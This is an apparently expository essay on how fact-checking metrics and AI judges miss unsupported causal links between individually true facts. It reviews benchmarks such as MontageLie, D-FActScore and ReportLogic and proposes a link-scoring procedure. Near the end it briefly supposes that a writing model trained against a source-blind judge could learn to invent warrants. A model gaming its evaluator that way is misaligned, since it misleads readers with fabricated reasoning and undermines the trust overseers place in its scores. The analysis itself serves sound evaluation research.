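Let A be the list of atomic facts in a text y, |A| the number of facts in it, and s(a) a value that is 1 if the source supports fact a and 0 otherwise. Then

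FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ s(a), summed over every a in A

A model's overall score is the average over its responses, leaving out those in which it declined to answer.

Min and colleagues first had people score biographies. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5%. Those models are out of date, but the measure is still in use, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version.

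### What splitting removes

Suppose a model has the two news stories about the museum and writes, "The museum dropped its entry fee in 2019, and attendance therefore rose by 30% the following year." A splitter could produce four atomic facts:

| Atomic fact | Support |
| --- | --- |
| The museum dropped its entry fee. | First news story |
| It dropped the fee in 2019. | First news story |
| Attendance rose by 30%. | Second news story |
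| The rise came in 2020. | Second news story |

All four facts have sources, so the score is 100%. But the check leaves out "therefore", which belongs to neither half of the sentence. Such words are sometimes only a matter of style, though readers may still take them as claims. Zhao and colleagues found that phrases such as "therefore, in the long run" can give a report "rhetorical flow" without establishing how two passages are related.

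A splitter could also keep the link as a fifth fact, "Attendance rose because the museum dropped its fee". If the checker rejects this fact, the score falls to 4/5, or 80%. But the checker may accept the link because it will find passages about both the fee and the attendance. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the checker, most of its errors came from accepting unsupported facts.

The penalty also shrinks as the text gets longer. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts on average, so one false causal claim would lower the score by less than three percentage points, the same as a wrong birthplace.

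Links between sentences are lost even earlier, because FActScore's splitter receives one sentence at a time. When it splits "Attendance therefore rose by 30%", it doesn't have the earlier sentence that "therefore" refers to. The score is also based on a sum, so it doesn't change if a writer rearranges true statements to make an effect seem to come before its cause.

Checking facts one at a time works somewhat better for fact-to-topic links, because the subject's name is often part of the fact. A splitter would probably keep the words "in Lahaina" in the sentence about religion, and a checker could then find that the source doesn't mention the town.

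The human annotators could also label a fact as irrelevant, which lowered the score as much as labeling it unsupported. In about a quarter of Perplexity's biographies, they found sentences that had nothing to do with the person, often because the system had copied unrelated search results. The automatic version labels facts only as true or false, so it has no label for irrelevant ones.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. Chiang and Lee (2024) point out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* that such measures also assume a combination of true claims is itself true. They give the absurd example that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are correct, so checking each one would find no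 error.

Min and colleagues warned that FActScore might not suit nuanced human writing that includes "intentional or implicit deception". This weakness also matters for machine-written text, where a false implication can arise without any intent to deceive.

### Why a citation check can pass the same sentence

Citation checks usually cover whole sentences, so they should catch unsupported links better than checking facts one at a time. Under the recall measure of Gao and colleagues, the museum sentence should fail because the two stories together don't entail it, but in practice it can still pass.

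Some checkers split a sentence into separate claims before checking it. *Wyvern* (2026) describes a system that writes reports from several kinds of media. One AI agent divides the draft into atomic claims, and another judges each claim independently, using the same references for all the claims from one passage. The second agent starts with summaries of the references and consults the full text only if a claim looks unsupported. It could confirm the museum's fee from one story and the attendance from the other without checking the "therefore" that connects them.

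A judge who reads the whole sentence can make the same mistake by combining two sources that each support part of it. Combining sources works for a list, such as the two health benefits of cycling, but not for a causal link that neither source covers.

Models that judge entailment can also miss small differences. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an automatic evaluator may accept one sentence as support for another on a similar topic even if their dates differ. These models are probably more likely to miss an unsupported "therefore" than a wrong date.

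The survey recommends a sentence with two clauses and two sources as a test. The sources should jointly support both clauses, each citation should contribute some support, and the answer should keep the facts the user requested. The museum sentence could meet all three conditions, because none of them explicitly covers the relation between the clauses. The survey does note elsewhere that adding a plausible cause to a summary can introduce an unsupported claim even when every name is correct.

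### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether automatic checkers detect false stories built from true events. They named their benchmark MontageLie, after the film technique of giving scenes a new meaning by rearranging them.

Their introductory example has three events: Mike hit Amy, Mike and Amy broke up, and Amy went to the movies with John. In that order, Amy's relationship with a violent partner ends and she later goes out with someone else. If the outing with John comes first, the same three sentences suggest that it provoked the violence, and part of the blame shifts to Amy.

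The benchmark uses longer stories. It has 1,303 instances, of which 666 come from transcripts of TV series and 637 from literary texts. Each source text comes with an accurate summary. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260. Zheng and colleagues made four false versions of each summary in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split the summary into a chronological list of events.
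2. A program shuffled the list by a controlled amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary from the shuffled list. It received one event at a time, with the instruction that each new event happened after the existing text.

The researchers supplied the events singly because models that received the whole list often failed to keep its order.

To measure the shuffling, they counted inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong relative order. For n events,

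ShuffleD = number of inversions / (n(n − 1) / 2)

ShuffleD is 0 for the original order and 1 for a complete reversal. Moving Amy's outing to the front puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order, so ShuffleD is 2/3. The "easy" false summaries have values of 0.80 to 0.90. The "extreme" ones stay close to the true story, with values of 0.05 to 0.15, so an extreme summary of ten events has only three to six of its 45 pairs in the wrong order.

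A story can also present events out of order without misleading anyone, as in a flashback. GPT-4o-mini therefore rewrote every true and false summary with a different narrative technique while keeping its meaning. A checker that treated every change of order as an error would reject some of the true versions.

Human annotators checked 200 of the false summaries. At each level of difficulty, they judged that at least 96% changed the meaning of the story and at least 98% left the individual events intact.

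Zheng and colleagues reported the results as AUC-ROC, the probability that a checker gives a randomly chosen true summary a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Chance performance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Checker | What it examines | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
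| SummaC-Conv | Sentences | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| ROUGE-L | Overlap in wording | 53.91 | 54.15 | 53.91 | 54.40 | 54.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 61.14 | 60.87 | 58.41 | 54.44 | 58.71 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |

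FActScore did no better than chance at any level, as expected from its formula. In this test it used GPT-4o-mini, which scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole summary. Splitting the summary into separate facts therefore removed nearly all of the model's modest ability to tell the true stories from the false ones.

AlignScore and SummaC-Conv seem slightly better than chance, but they did about as well on lightly shuffled stories as on heavily shuffled ones. ROUGE-L, which only compares wording, also did about equally well on both. The checkers' scores may reflect differences in style, since people wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the false ones. If so, scoring a few points above 50 does not show that they detected the false order.

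The larger models that read the whole text did worse when the false story was more similar to the true one, which suggests that they were following the events to some extent. But even the best averaged only 64, so giving an AI judge the whole text does not reliably solve the problem.

### Checking the order of events

Zheng and colleagues also built a checker, DoveScore, that takes the order of events into account. It divides a text into descriptive facts, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", and events, such as "Mike hit Amy". It compares each of these with the source, checks whether the events are in the right order, and combines the results into a weighted score. In the false story about Amy, each fact would pass on its own, but the wrong order of events would lower the score.

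DoveScore beat methods that check facts or sentences separately by more than 8 percentage points. AlignScore, one of those methods, averaged 56.63, which implies a score of about 65 for DoveScore, roughly the same as GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. DoveScore clearly improves on FActScore, but it still often fails to rank the true story above the false one.

Correct order also doesn't establish a cause. The museum dropped its fee before attendance rose, so DoveScore would have no basis for penalizing the "therefore". Most false causal claims in ordinary reports probably get the order right, because writers rarely present something as the cause of an earlier event. Checking the order doesn't help with claims about importance or general character either, such as the one about religion in Lahaina.

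### Several people in one biography

Chiang and Lee studied another kind of false combination, in which a model merges facts about several people with the same name. When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, Meta's Llama 2 13B wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. A swimmer named Dick Hanley was born in 1936, and a different Dick Hanley, from American football, died in 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact in it.

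To test this systematically, Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or other subjects. They retrieved the five best-matching passages for each name and asked models to write a biography from them. They left the page titles in the prompt, which often distinguished the people, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

They then modified FActScore to take identity into account. Their measure, D-FActScore, first puts two facts in the same group if a reader without outside knowledge might think that they concern the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks all the facts in the group against that page only. If A_i is a group of facts and C_i is its page, then

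D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ_i Σ s(a, C_i), with the inner sum over every a in A_i

Here, s(a, C_i) is 1 if page C_i supports fact a and 0 otherwise. Suppose a biography contains ten facts, six from the swimmer's page and four from the football page. Its FActScore is 100%. If readers would take it to be about one man, its D-FActScore is 60%, because the swimmer's page supports only six of the facts.

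A language model's biography of the historian and explorer John Hemming said that he "went on to study" at one school and then took a physics degree at Oxford. The school and the degree belonged to two other people named John Hemming. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. For each biography, they also counted how many different people a reader would recognise and how many the facts came from.

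| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would recognise | Actual people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Chiang and Lee summarise the gap for open models as more than 10%. Llama 2's gap was 16.4 points, but Tulu's was 8.7. The gaps were smaller when scored automatically, although the automatic method also gave higher D-FActScores than the annotators did on the same texts.

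The new measure reversed the two open models' FActScore ranking. Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which raised its FActScore. Tulu copied less but was better at keeping facts about different people separate. A developer who chose between them by FActScore would therefore have picked the model that wrote more misleading biographies.

Citation recall has the same weakness in principle, because each sentence of a merged biography can be fully supported by its own citation. However, Chiang and Lee did not observe a text with high recall and a false overall story, because the models cited too poorly, with average recall ranging from about 55% to 73%.

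D-FActScore accounts for one kind of relation between facts, whether they concern the same person. It would not detect the false "because" in the Mount Fuji example, and Chiang and Lee left that problem to future work.

### Fact-checkers that keep more of the sentence

Some newer fact-checkers try to preserve the relations that simple splitting loses. TriQua represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and can attach qualifiers for details such as time, place, cause or sequence. It might represent the museum sentence like this:

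- museum, dropped, entry fee (time: 2019)
- attendance, rose by, 30% (time: 2020; cause: end of the entry fee)

Each core fact and each qualifier counts as one unit, which makes five. A good checker would mark only the cause as faulty, for a score of 4/5.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested TriQua on 157 of ChatGPT's biographies from the FActScore study. Its scores correlated with the human scores at about 0.9 for each of the five models used to do the checking. But the human scores were shares of supported atomic facts, so the correlation does not show that TriQua catches false causes. TriQua also needs the text to state the cause. If the order of two sentences only implies it, the splitter may have nothing to record as a qualifier.

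*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs a model to list the relationships in a sentence, such as "X happened because Y", before splitting it into atomic claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) tests the split afterwards by merging the atomic claims and estimating the probability that they support the original statement. The four facts about the museum should score low, because together they do not establish the "therefore". A low score would show that the split had lost something, but somebody would still have to check the missing link against the sources.

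Another option is to check whole sentences. Huang and colleagues check each sentence of a report as a unit, with the full report as context, partly to avoid errors in splitting. If the evidence for any part of a sentence is inconclusive, they label the whole sentence inconclusive. The museum sentence should then fail, provided that the checker treats "therefore" as a claim. The drawback is that a long sentence with one small error can get the same label as one with no support at all, which is why Min and colleagues used atomic facts.

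*ElementCheck* (2026) treats simple and complex sentences differently. It prompts a model to judge how much a sentence would benefit from being split into "multiple interdependent atomic facts", and the prompt lists dense causal and temporal connections as a sign of complexity. The sentences with the most links are therefore the strongest candidates for splitting, which can lose those links unless the checker later considers the facts together.

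Even a checker that judges each sentence correctly may miss relations between facts in a long text. *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs* reports that existing methods fail to capture dependencies between facts that are far apart.

### How far the results apply to ordinary reports

Both main experiments made false combinations unusually common. Zheng and colleagues deliberately wrote false stories, and Chiang and Lee chose names likely to confuse a model. Most subjects of a report don't share their name with several other people in the search results, so merged identities should be rarer in ordinary use.

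The false stories in MontageLie also contradict their sources, which establish the true order. An unsupported link in a report usually goes beyond the sources without contradicting them, as in the museum example. Such a link is often a milder error and may even be true, but it may also be harder to detect because the checker has no conflicting passage to find. We therefore can't use the AUC scores to calculate what share of unsupported links a checker would miss in a typical report, and neither experiment measured that share.

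The models tested are also old. GPT-4o-mini was the best checker on MontageLie, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with the leading models of 2026. Current models would probably be better at following a story and at keeping people with the same name apart, but stronger reasoning doesn't guarantee protection. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 model families and found that misleading combinations of true information often led them to false conclusions, and that models specialised in reasoning were more susceptible.

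Using a better model in FActScore would do little to solve the problem of order. The model might check each fact more accurately, but it would still check them separately, and the true and false versions of Amy's story contain the same three facts.

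## Why readers and AI judges miss them too

People and AI judges who read the whole sentence about the museum see the "therefore" that a fact-by-fact check discards, but they often accept it anyway. Writers normally leave out steps that readers can fill in, and competent readers fill them in so easily that they may not notice when no evidence supports a missing step.

### How readers connect sentences

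Psychologists call such a step a bridging inference. In an example from *The role of working memory capacity and knowledge access in text inference* (Singer and Ritchot, 1996), a spy throws a report into the fire and ashes float up the chimney. Readers work out that the report burned without being told.

Singer and Ritchot also summarise earlier experiments on how people make these connections. Participants read that Dorothy either poured a bucket of water on a bonfire or placed the bucket beside it, and then that the fire went out. When asked "Does water extinguish fire?", they answered faster if they had read that she poured the water, presumably because they had already used the fact that water extinguishes fire to connect the two sentences.

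Two further experiments ruled out simpler explanations. In one, the difference disappeared when participants read only the first sentence, so the wording about pouring did not prompt the answer by itself. In the other, the difference remained when the question came at the end of a short story, so participants were not just finishing their thoughts about the last sentence.

On this account, readers check a connection against their general knowledge before they accept it. "Free entry attracts visitors" fits that knowledge, so the museum sentence seems reasonable. But general knowledge can't show whether free entry caused this rise or whether either news story gives a reason for it. An unsupported link that fits common knowledge should therefore be especially easy to miss.

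### Readers who don't know the subject

People who ask for a report often know little about its subject, so they may not know the general fact needed to link two statements. In *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, Noordman, Vonk and colleagues describe what readers do in that situation. One of their texts stated that chlorine compounds make good propellants for spray cans because they react with almost no other substance. The text left out the linking fact that a propellant must not react with the product in the can, and the participants were unfamiliar with it.

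Some participants read a version that stated this warrant beforehand. The others should have needed extra time to work it out, but on average they read such "because" sentences in 3.9 seconds instead of 3.8, which was not a significant difference. They did take about 0.3 seconds longer when they later had to confirm the warrant. Apparently they had read past the "because" and worked out the reason only then.

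In a second experiment, an earlier sentence stated that propellants *must* combine with the product, which contradicts the argument. Among participants asked to look for possible improvements to the texts, 76% missed the contradiction. Even among those who knew there might be an inconsistency, 45% missed it.

Doctoral students in economics slowed down when a text about inflation and exports omitted a causal step, which suggests that they were supplying it. Students from other fields, who knew the terms but not how they were related, did not slow down significantly. Both groups can therefore miss an unsupported link, because experts may fill in a plausible justification and non-experts may never look for one.

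The evidence is mixed on whether readers infer a cause from the order of two sentences alone. Readers of the bonfire text seemed to infer one without a connecting word. But in two experiments that Noordman and colleagues describe, readers of everyday stories, such as one about a traffic jam and a delay, seemed to infer a cause only when the text contained "because". Implied links may therefore mislead fewer readers than stated ones.

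### How AI judges treat missing steps

AI judges may overlook missing steps too. In *LogicGraph* (2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues warn that AI judges can easily miss subtle logical errors. The researchers asked models to prove conclusions from a list of premises. In one puzzle, the proof that Emma can enter a vault needs two premises about a security escort. If a model leaves one out and the judge assumes it, the judge will accept an incomplete proof.

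Even with reference solutions to help in judging the proofs, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human experts on the validity of 71% to 84% of them. In another method, a language model translated each step into formal logic, and a theorem prover, which has no general knowledge to fill gaps with, checked whether the step followed from the stated premises. This method agreed with the experts on about 95% of proofs.

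That method suits puzzles, which state every premise. Ordinary reports rely on much unstated general knowledge, so a prover that rejected every incomplete argument would also reject many good ones.

Sometimes an AI judge notices an error and still doesn't penalise it enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares AI and expert grades for students' mathematical solutions. In two of its examples, the judge named the student's key error but gave too high a score. The judge tended to be lenient when the solution seemed to be going in the right direction or reached the correct answer.

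### Judging the logic of whole reports

ReportLogic, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that applies Toulmin's scheme to deep research reports, is the most direct test of whether people and AI judges notice weak reasoning in long texts. It divides logical quality into three layers with eight dimensions. The last two columns show how well human annotators agreed when given fixed definitions of the dimensions and when given questions written for each case.

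| Layer | Dimension | What a good report does | Kappa, fixed definitions | Kappa, case-specific questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macro-logic | Task alignment and claim clarity | Answers the question with a clear central claim | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Macro-logic | Global coherence | Gives each section a role in the argument | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Macro-logic | Internal consistency | Keeps its figures, definitions and positions compatible | 0.35 | 0.42 |
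| Expositional logic | Concept introduction and transition | Gives the background before new ideas | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Expositional logic | Local coherence | Connects neighbouring sentences and paragraphs | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Structural logic | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Supports its main claims with specific evidence | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Structural logic | Warrants and causal reasoning | Explains why the evidence supports the conclusion | 0.73 | 0.73 |
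| Structural logic | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Limits its claims and considers exceptions | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The warrants dimension most closely matches fact-to-fact links, while the qualifiers dimension is closest to overspeculation. In one example of a missing warrant, a report stated that growth in the biomedical industry had driven demand for cell lysis devices, which break cells open. It didn't explain which laboratory work had expanded or why that work required more devices. Many readers would accept the claim because a growing industry usually buys more equipment.

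Four language models wrote the reports from retrieved documents. For each pair of reports on the same question, three annotators independently chose a winner or a tie on each dimension and overall. The majority decided, and an expert settled the remaining disputes. The 25 annotators had at least a master's degree in a field such as linguistics, philosophy or technical writing, and they labelled 1,572 pairs.

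To make the standards clearer, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a question for each dimension of each pair. For example, annotators might have to judge which report gives more specific evidence that a carbon tax reduces emissions and explains how this evidence justifies the conclusion. They also received a good example, a bad example, and hints about where to look.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of these instructions on a sample of 200 pairs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

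| Instructions | Kappa | Average agreement between two annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rubric | 0.37 | 70.1% |
| Fixed definitions | 0.67 | 78.7% |
| Case-specific questions | 0.71 | 81.7% |

Without a rubric, trained annotators agreed with each other about as poorly as the Wikipedia editors who rated STORM. Most of the improvement in agreement came from the fixed definitions, and the case-specific questions made no difference to agreement on warrants.

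The rise in kappa also looks larger than the rise in simple agreement. The figures imply that chance agreement fell from about 53% without a rubric to 37% with the case-specific questions, which accounts for part of the rise in kappa. Agreement also doesn't prove that the annotators found every gap. If a question directs all three to one passage, they can agree about it and overlook an unsupported link elsewhere.

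### Agreement between AI judges and people

Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, LogicJudge, on nearly 30,000 comparisons. They kept only those in which o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose the same winner, regardless of which report came first. This removes many doubtful labels, but it also means LogicJudge learned from other AI judges. If all three habitually fill in a certain kind of gap in a report's reasoning, LogicJudge could learn to do the same.

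The next table shows how often each judge chose the same winner as the human annotators. A match counted only if the judge chose that winner with the reports in both orders, so random guessing would succeed on at most about a quarter of the pairs. The last two columns cover questions from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu, in China, and Quora, in the United States.

| Judge | Deep research | Zhihu | Quora |
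| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 62.75% | 71.60% | 70.33% |
| o3 | 63.73% | 71.70% | 69.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.63% | 74.00% | 70.00% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.53% | 71.70% | 69.67% |
| LogicJudge | 74.50% | 75.00% | 73.00% |

LogicJudge did best on all three sets, but the deep research set had only 102 pairs, drawn from 17 questions. LogicJudge agreed with the annotators on 76 pairs, GPT-5 on 64, and Qwen3-Max, which had no special training for the task, on 75. A one-pair lead over Qwen3-Max is no evidence that LogicJudge's training helped on deep research questions. The larger Zhihu set gives somewhat better evidence that the training helped in general.

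### Reports with deliberate flaws

In a separate test on 300 cases, Zhao and colleagues had judges compare an original report with an altered version. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the alterations, and two annotators screened them. Some altered versions had a flaw in one dimension, such as a missing warrant. A judge missed the flaw if it preferred the altered report on that dimension or called the two equal.

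DeepSeek-V3 was the easiest to fool on nearly every dimension. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max were much harder to fool. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had particular trouble with warrants and local coherence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models tend to infer the missing warrant and smooth over the break between sentences.

That is their interpretation, and they didn't test it directly. It would fit the way human experts read, but missing a flaw doesn't prove that a judge repaired it. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, missed even more flaws. Comparing o3's written reasoning on the flaws it caught with its reasoning on the flaws it missed could provide better evidence, although a model doesn't always write down every assumption it makes.

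Other alterations were supposed to change only the presentation. Lengthening a report by repeating its points in different words most consistently won judges' preference. Adding headings and numbering, or labelling existing statements as "evidence", also swayed some judges. LogicJudge was relatively robust overall, but it was also vulnerable to length, and it had more trouble with flaws in local coherence.

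One of the published alterations seems to contain an unsupported link, although both annotators had to agree that a version added no new claims before the researchers could use it. The original passage said that technology, regulation and customers' expectations were driving rapid change in finance, and called this a departure from the slower changes of the late 20th century. The altered version explained this departure with the words "Because these forces are acting together rather than in isolation". The alteration was only supposed to make existing reasoning explicit, but the original excerpt gives no such reason.

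### How citations affect trust

Readers may question a link even less when a citation follows it. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people put questions to two anonymous search-based models and voted for the better answer. The researchers analysed about 12,000 votes to see which features made an answer more likely to win. For two answers that are otherwise evenly matched, their model amounts to

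P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βx))

Here, x is answer A's advantage on some feature, measured on a standardised scale, and β measures how much that feature matters. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

Miroyan and colleagues then used an AI system to check whether the cited pages supported the text in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Both give a chance of about 57%. The "irrelevant" group included invented connections and inferences that departed subtly from the source, so it contained at least some unsupported links.

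These results are correlations. Users may have voted for answers with many citations because those answers were also more thorough. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) separated the effect of references from that of thoroughness by showing 4,927 American adults the same text with or without references. The text came from Google's AI Overviews and covered subjects such as gun control and vaccines. References increased trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or not. The invalid ones included broken links and invented sources.

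The results of a smaller experiment partly conflict with this. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate its answers. Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. But they trusted answers with random citations, taken from other participants' questions, less than answers with valid ones.

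Random citations are easier to recognise, because their web addresses often point to a completely different subject. A page cited for an unsupported link usually covers roughly the right subject, so it would give a reader less reason for suspicion. Participants checked a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%), even though Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation to display its address as a check.

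Expert readers seem harder to impress with extra citations. According to *SciArena* (2025), researchers who compared answers to scientific questions preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons, allowing for differences in length and content. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's relative number of citations lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the variety of its sources raised it by 1.8 points.

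Hou and colleagues gave the same answers to four AI judges, which could not open the sources. All four favoured a wider variety of sources more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. The judges differed on the number of citations, and one, Skywork, strongly preferred fewer. A judge that cannot open the sources can reward text for looking well researched, but it cannot tell whether the sources support the text. Removing the citations, as RACE does, avoids this bias but leaves the judge with even less information about where a claim came from.

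### Whether rubrics and trained judges solve the problem

Clear criteria and training help. LogicJudge's 74.5% is not far below the 82% agreement between pairs of human annotators, and some of its apparent errors may be in cases where people also disagree. Several general-purpose models also resisted the deliberate flaws fairly well, and models from late 2026 may do better.

But the judge still disagrees with people on about one in four comparisons, and comparing two reports is easier than finding the faults in one. The judge has both versions and a set of questions about where they differ. It can correctly choose the better report without identifying any unsupported links, even if that report contains a dozen. Someone who receives only one report can't find what is missing by comparing it with another version.

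ReportLogic also assesses the reasoning within a report, not its factual accuracy. LogicJudge receives the question, the rubric and the two reports, but not the sources. Suppose the museum report added that attendance rose because families who could not afford the old fee began to visit. This would supply the missing warrant and could earn a better score, although neither news story mentions those families. Training a writing model to score well with such a judge might therefore lead it to invent warrants instead of omitting them.

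## How to check a text for unsupported links

Anyone who checks links needs the sources as well as the report, because the report alone does not show whether a warrant came from a source or from the model that wrote the report. A person or a language model can follow the procedure below. Several published tools automate parts of it, but none covers every step.

### The procedure

1. Mark every statement that joins two facts or ties a fact to the subject. Words such as "because", "so" and "similarly" give many of these links away. To find implied links, look at each pair of neighbouring sentences and ask why one follows the other. If a reader would take one as the cause or explanation of the other, mark the pair.
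2. Write out each link as a small argument, with the conclusion in one sentence and the evidence in another.
3. Write the missing warrant as a full sentence. It should say what else must be true for the evidence to establish the conclusion.
4. Look for a source that states the conclusion, or that states the warrant about this particular case. Read beyond the passage that supports the fact, because a limitation elsewhere in the source may rule out the link.
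5. If no source does this, ask whether the sources together entail the conclusion. The checker may add only arithmetic, the meanings of words and undisputed general knowledge.
6. Give the link one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Supported | A source makes the link, or the sources together establish it. |
| Marked inference | The sources give a reason for the link without establishing it, and the text presents it as an inference with suitable caution. |
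| Unsupported | The sources do not establish the link, but the text states or implies it as if they did. |
| Irrelevant | The fact has no connection to the subject that would justify including it. |

A simple score can summarise the result. Let K be the list of links in a text y, |K| the number of links, and t(k) a value that is 1 if link k is supported and 0 otherwise. Then

Link score(y) = (1 / |K|) × Σ t(k), summed over every k in K

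The formula has the same form as FActScore but counts links instead of facts. Marked inferences do not count as supported, so a cautious analysis can have a low link score without being faulty. A checker should therefore also give the number of links with each label.

### An illustration

The following paragraph, from an imaginary article about a bridge, is an illustration. The town, the engineer and the sources are all fictional.

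> The ferry at Estby stopped running in 1962, three years before the Estby Bridge opened in 1965. After the bridge opened, the town's population fell from 9,000 to 6,000 by 1980. Young adults are the group most likely to leave small towns, so they probably accounted for much of the decline. The bridge's engineer, Ada Holm, also owned one of the country's largest collections of clocks.

The paragraph contains six facts, and each has a source:

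1. The ferry stopped running in 1962 (a local newspaper).
2. The bridge opened in 1965 (a history of the county's roads).
3. The town's population fell from 9,000 in 1965 to 6,000 in 1980 (census figures).
4. Young adults are the group most likely to leave small towns (a national study).
5. Ada Holm was the bridge's engineer (a biography).
6. Holm owned one of the country's largest collections of clocks (the same biography).

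The fact score is 6/6. The paragraph also contains four links.

| Words in the text | Conclusion | Missing warrant | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "three years before" | The ferry stopped three years before the bridge opened. | None, apart from subtraction | Supported |
| "After the bridge opened" | The bridge caused the population to fall. | People left because of the bridge and would otherwise have stayed. | Unsupported |
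| "so they probably" | Young adults accounted for much of Estby's decline. | Estby followed the national pattern, and the decline came mainly from people moving away. | Marked inference |
| "also" | Holm's clocks belong in an account of the bridge. | Her collecting had some bearing on the bridge. | Irrelevant |

The link score is 1/4. No source mentions the three-year interval, but the newspaper and the road history together establish it.

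The checker has to look for a passage that explains why the population fell. The census contains only numbers, and the road history ends with the opening ceremony. The newspaper might report that Estby's cannery closed in 1966, which would suggest a different cause.

The national study gives a reason to suspect that young adults made up much of the loss, and "probably" marks this as an inference. The biography covers both the bridge and the clocks but does not connect them, and more careful wording would not make the clocks relevant.

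### Where two checkers could differ

Another careful checker might disagree with three of these labels. "After the bridge opened" could just date the decline, in which case the sources support it. The experiments on how readers infer causes from the order of events gave mixed results, so neither reading is clearly wrong.

The statement about young adults is also debatable. The national study doesn't show how many people left Estby or died there, and a strict checker could accept "may have" but reject "probably". The clocks would be relevant in a biography of Holm, and some editors would allow a sentence about an engineer's hobby in an article about her bridge.

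Checkers who agree on all six facts can also disagree about how many links there are. One checker might read the opening sentence as implying that the ferry stopped because the bridge was coming. Adding this as a fifth, unsupported link would lower the score to 1/5. Another checker who kept the list of four but read "After" as a date would give 2/4.

Two people should agree on the list of links, then label each link independently. Disagreements between their labels are useful because readers may be just as divided about what a sentence implies.

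### Marking the links automatically

*CompareDR*, the benchmark for deep research reports, includes a method for the first step. A language model turns each report into a graph of claims and the relations between them. A relation can be support, qualification, rebuttal or synthesis. In synthesis, the report considers several factors together without one proving another. When the report explicitly draws an inference, for example with "therefore", the model must record a direct relation between the premise and the conclusion. This preserves the connections that splitting a text into atomic facts tends to lose.

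Implied links are harder. The model may reconstruct a connection the author left unstated if it labels the connection as reconstructed. But its instructions also include "Do not add links based on proximity". This precaution is sensible because the model could otherwise attribute arguments to the author that they never made, but it might also keep the suggestion that the bridge emptied Estby out of the graph.

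The graph records a report's argument, whether or not the sources support it. Its benefit is also uncertain. An AI judge agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs of reports when it used the graphs, and on 67 when it used ordinary summaries linked to passages in the reports. The version with summaries also left some source checks out of the comparison, so even this small difference may not come from the graphs. Nobody in the study counted how many links the graphs missed.

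### Writing out the missing warrant

The best evidence on the third step comes from false health claims that cite real research. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, treat each claim as the conclusion of an argument with a missing part. Let p₀ be an accurate statement of something the study found, c the false claim, and f₁ to fₙ the fallacious premises that someone would need to get from one to the other. Then

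p₀ ⇏ c, but {p₀, f₁, …, fₙ} ⇒ c

The arrow means strong support rather than strict logical proof, because studies of the natural world rarely prove anything in that sense.

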